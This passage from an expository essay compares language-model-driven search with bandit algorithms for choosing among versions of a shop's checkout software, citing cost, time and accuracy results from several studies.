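In *What Should an LLM Know?*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) measured the downside of language-model advice on a narrower version of the checkout task, where the agent can change only the software's settings. They allowed 24 measurements on each of 49 datasets. The language model saw four measured configurations and proposed four more, and a simple statistical classifier chose the remaining 16. In the most thorough version, the model listed rules for good settings and then checked each proposal against them. The "best group" in the table contains every method that tied statistically for first place.

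| Method | Model calls | Cost (US cents) | Time (seconds) | In the best group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone (EZR) | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 34 of 49 |
| One direct request | 1 | 0.03 | 2.4 | 36 of 49 |
| Rules listed but not checked | 3 | 0.15 | 80 | 36 of 49 |
| Rules listed and checked | 7 | 0.54 | 210 | 44 of 49 |

Listing the rules helped only when the model also checked its proposals against them. Supplying manuals or other documents didn't help overall. The checked version's average distance from the ideal result was 0.186, only about 5% below EZR's 0.195. On eight datasets that Srinivasan and Menzies also used for a study with human experts, the checked version was in the best group five times. EZR and a version whose rules the experts had corrected were each in it seven times.

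Half a cent is negligible if each measurement requires compiling and running a large program. The three and a half minutes matter more if measurements are quick. Letting the language model do the statistics can be far slower and more expensive. In one of Harris and Slivkins's experiments, giving GPT-4 a tool to run its own code raised the cost from a few dollars to about $70 and the time from under five minutes to more than six hours.

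These results describe only search within a list. The datasets are tables of past measurements, so each proposal was replaced with the nearest recorded configuration. A proposal better than anything in the table could therefore not score higher than the best recorded configuration.

### Is a guarantee on a simplified problem worth having?

The argument for the guarantee is that people can inspect the simplification. The shop's engineers can read a list of twenty changes, see how much weight each prior carries, and notice that a reward for speed leaves out the fraud check. If the results disappoint, they can use the logs to check how well the algorithm chose among the options it had. When a language model runs the whole search, they can't separate the quality of the options from the quality of the choices among them, and Redko and colleagues' experiments show that the model's search can be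 greedy even when it is prompted to search differently.

The case against this division of labour is that no proof covers the hard part of the task, which is deciding which versions to write and what to measure. The designer and the language model do that before the first round. Choosing among twenty finished versions is easier, and the shop could do it with an ordinary customer trial. Inspecting the list of versions and measures helps less than it seems to, because it's easier to find a mistake in a list than to notice what the list leaves out.

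The translation into a bandit also discards information. When a test fails, the bandit receives only a zero, while a language model can read the error message and correct the fault. In Menet and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-235B solved 64% of the BigCodeBenchHard tasks within ten rounds when it received feedback from the true tests. When it wrote ten programs without feedback, at least one was correct in only 46% of tasks, so a bandit choosing among those ten could do no better than 46%. The corresponding figures were 72% and 29% for the LeetCode puzzles, and 72% and 68% for the quantum tasks.

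The best argument for keeping beliefs as text is that a written summary, like Arumugam and Griffiths', can record an error message or a new kind of cause that a fixed model has no place for. Such a summary is not a posterior, however. The evidence for this approach is strongest where the feedback is reliable, as it was with the true tests. Qwen3 made no progress on BigCodeBenchHard when it used tests it had written itself.

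A designer can use both approaches on the same task, as REx does. A guarantee about choosing among the listed options is less useful when there is a large gap between the best listed option and the best possible one. The designer can find a lower bound on that gap by asking the language model for more options. If ten new versions of the checkout software raise the best average reward by 0.05 per customer, the old list was losing at least 500 in reward over 10,000 customers, more than the regret bound of 316. If the new versions don't raise it, the old list may already contain the best option, or the language model may be unable to generate a better one.
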